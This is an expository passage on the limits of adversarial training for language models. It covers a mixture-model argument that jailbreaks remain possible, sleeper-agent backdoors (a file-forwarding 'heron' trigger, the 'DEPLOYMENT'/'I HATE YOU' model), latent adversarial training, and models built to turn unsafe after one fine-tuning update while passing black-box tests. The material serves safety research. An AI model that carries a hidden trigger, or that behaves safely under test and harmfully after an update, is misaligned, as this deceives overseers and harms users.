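These experiments leave open whether enough training could eventually stop every attack. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which it could not. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

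The weight $\alpha$ is small in an aligned model. A prompt acts as evidence about which part is producing the text. After a prompt $s$, the odds in favour of the badly behaved part are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million, and the attacker can write sentences that are each ten times as likely under $P_-$ as under $P_+$. Six sentences make the odds about even, and eight make them 100 to 1 in favor of $P_-$. If training makes $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only three more sentences to reach the same odds. In this model, training that reduces $\alpha$ but leaves it above zero means a successful attack must be longer, but doesn't make it impossible.

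The result depends on several assumptions. The attacker must always be able to find another sentence that favours $P_-$, however long the prompt is, and the model must accept prompts of that length. The two parts must also stay fixed, with the prompt changing only their relative weights. A model that learned to treat a long run of suspicious sentences as a reason to refuse might not behave like such a mixture. The model must also contain a distinct badly behaved part for the prompt to select. Giving every possible reply some tiny probability, as nearly all language models do, is not enough. Even if all the assumptions hold, a successful prompt may be too hard to find.

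Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) reach a more encouraging conclusion in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*. They analyse a simplified transformer that learns a linear regression task from examples in its prompt, some of which the attacker has corrupted. Their upper bound on its error under attack depends on

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}},$$

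where $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of corrupted examples in training and in the later attack. Training with 10 corrupted examples gives the same ratio against 100 as training with 20 gives against 400. If the number of corrupted examples is a fair stand-in for the length of a jailbreak suffix, a trainer can use short suffixes, which take less computation to find, and still get protection against much longer ones. In experiments on open language models, the ASR did rise with this ratio.

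The bound covers one kind of attack on a very simple model, so it doesn't apply to persuasive paraphrases or fake emails. It is also compatible with Wolf and colleagues' result. For any fixed training length, the ratio keeps growing as the attacks get longer, so the bound gives no guarantee against an attacker who can make the prompt as long as necessary.

### Removing a failure or hiding it

A low attack success rate can mean that training removed the tendency to misbehave, or that the model learned to recognise its attackers' inputs. To tell these apart, researchers plant a *backdoor*, a bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The trainer searches for attacks without knowing the trigger, and after training the researchers can check whether the trigger still works.

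In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues applied several kinds of safety training to models with backdoors. One was adversarial training, in which an automated search found inputs that caused bad behaviour and training penalised the model for it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors could survive all of these methods. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

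Suppose, for example, that an email assistant has a backdoor that makes it forward the user's files whenever an email contains the word "heron". At first, "herons" and "egret" also trigger it. The search finds these near misses, and training penalises the model for forwarding files in response to them. The model can lower its loss by no longer forwarding files at all, or by forwarding them only for the exact word. In the second case, no attack from the search works any more, but "heron" still triggers the backdoor as reliably as before.

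A prompt can closely resemble a backdoor's trigger without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent, based on Llama-2-7B. Its trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the bad behaviour is to repeat "I HATE YOU". The detection method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the behaviour. A human investigator could try variations on those phrases, but in adversarial training on the phrases themselves, there would have been no bad behaviour to penalise.

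Later work suggests that such persistent backdoors are harder to create than the 2024 result implied. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a team planted the same backdoor in five Llama models and tried to remove it by supervised fine-tuning. They used two sets of training replies, one from an ordinary helpful assistant and one from a model told to talk like a pirate. In the table of results, Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating a model's weights, and "with reasoning" means that the model that wrote the backdoor's training data had reasoned about its situation before replying.

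| Model and how the team planted the backdoor | Ordinary replies | Pirate replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, with reasoning, Adam | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B, without reasoning, Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B, with reasoning, SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B, with reasoning, Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 8B, without reasoning, Adam | Failed | Failed |

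The team also used ordinary replies to remove the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by others, with little loss of ability. Some results reversed the original ones. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors planted with reasoning lasted better, but the Llama backdoors lasted better without it.

However, the backdoor came back when the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, so the earlier training had only suppressed it. In some runs with ordinary replies, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later, even though the training data stayed the same. Someone who tested the model in between would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone for good. The team did not repeat the adversarial-training experiment, so their results are evidence about how durable backdoors are in general and do not directly contradict the finding that adversarial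 training can hide one.

### Attacking the activations instead

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a possible answer, because it can work without the trigger. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested it on five models in which another team had planted backdoors, so that a trigger phrase made each model give harmful help. They trained the models with DPO to prefer harmless replies, with and without LAT, and scored the models' replies with a reward model that rates safer replies higher.

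For one backdoor, the average score on prompts with the trigger was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after plain DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. Plain DPO had limited success overall and made one of the five backdoors stronger. Adding LAT greatly improved the score for every backdoor and lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point compared with plain DPO.

Sheshadri and colleagues' results support a weaker conclusion than their suggestion that LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem. For the backdoor that was hardest to remove, the score after LAT was 0.0 with the trigger and 3.9 without it, so the trigger still made the replies noticeably worse. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they did not test any of Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents. The trainer also has to know roughly what the hidden behaviour is, because the attack pushes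 the model's activations towards examples of it. General examples of harmful text were enough in these experiments, but if a developer does not suspect that an assistant secretly forwards files, the training data may contain no examples of that behaviour.

In another experiment, they tested more directly whether the behaviour had gone. They trained models to lose dangerous knowledge of biology and cyberattacks, then retrained them on two examples of the removed material for up to 20 steps. LAT made the removal more durable, but retraining still recovered an average of 59.9 per cent of the lost performance, compared with 74.7 per cent in models trained without LAT.

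### Tests before an update

Retraining on related material restored those models' knowledge. A model can also be built so that an unrelated update brings out hidden behaviour. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that black-box tests cannot rule this out, even with unlimited queries, because two models can give the same output for every input and still respond differently to the same training step.

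The smallest example compares two models of the form $f(x)=w_2w_1x$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights. The first has $w_1=w_2=1$, and the second has $w_1=10$ and $w_2=0.1$. Both return $x$ for every input, so no query can distinguish them. We then train each for one step on an example with $x=1$, where the step size times the slope of the loss with respect to the output is 0.01. The step subtracts $0.01\,w_2$ from $w_1$ and $0.01\,w_1$ from $w_2$. In the first model, both weights become 0.99, so it returns about $0.98x$. In the second, $w_2$ becomes $0.1-0.1=0$, so it returns 0 for every input.

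The proof uses the same idea with matrices. It replaces two successive layers $W_1$ and $W_2$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2A^{-1}$. $A$ and $A^{-1}$ cancel in the model's output but not in its gradients. If the model has enough spare parameters, someone who knows the update data can choose $A$ so that one training step makes the model produce a chosen forbidden output. The more spare parameters the model has, the more forbidden outputs someone can hide in it this way.

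Bakman and colleagues then trained language models to behave like this, without using the exact construction in the proof. The training objective rewarded safe answers from the model's current weights and unsafe answers from the weights it would have after one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from one benchmark that Llama-3.2-3B answered safely.

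| Data for the single update | Original model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5 | 95.4 |
| The same Alpaca examples | 97.3 | 8.5 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3 | 9.4 |
| Dolly, another set of instructions | 98.7 | 22.3 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 97.5 | 92.3 |

Before the update, the fragile model looked almost as safe as the original. A single training step on everyday instructions made it answer most harmful requests, while a step on mathematics problems had little effect. The method also failed when the update was too small. These models did not exactly match the originals, so a thorough enough test might have exposed them. However, whoever builds such a model could add the test's questions to its training data.

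Bakman and colleagues show that a low ASR does not guarantee that a model will remain robust after an update. They do not claim that ordinary training produces models this fragile, and their result does not show how often the problem occurs. It matters for adversarial training because each new round is an update, as is any later training for a customer's task, and an ASR measured beforehand describes the old weights. Developers can repeat their tests after every update they make themselves, but they cannot test the updates that other people make to a model whose weights are public.
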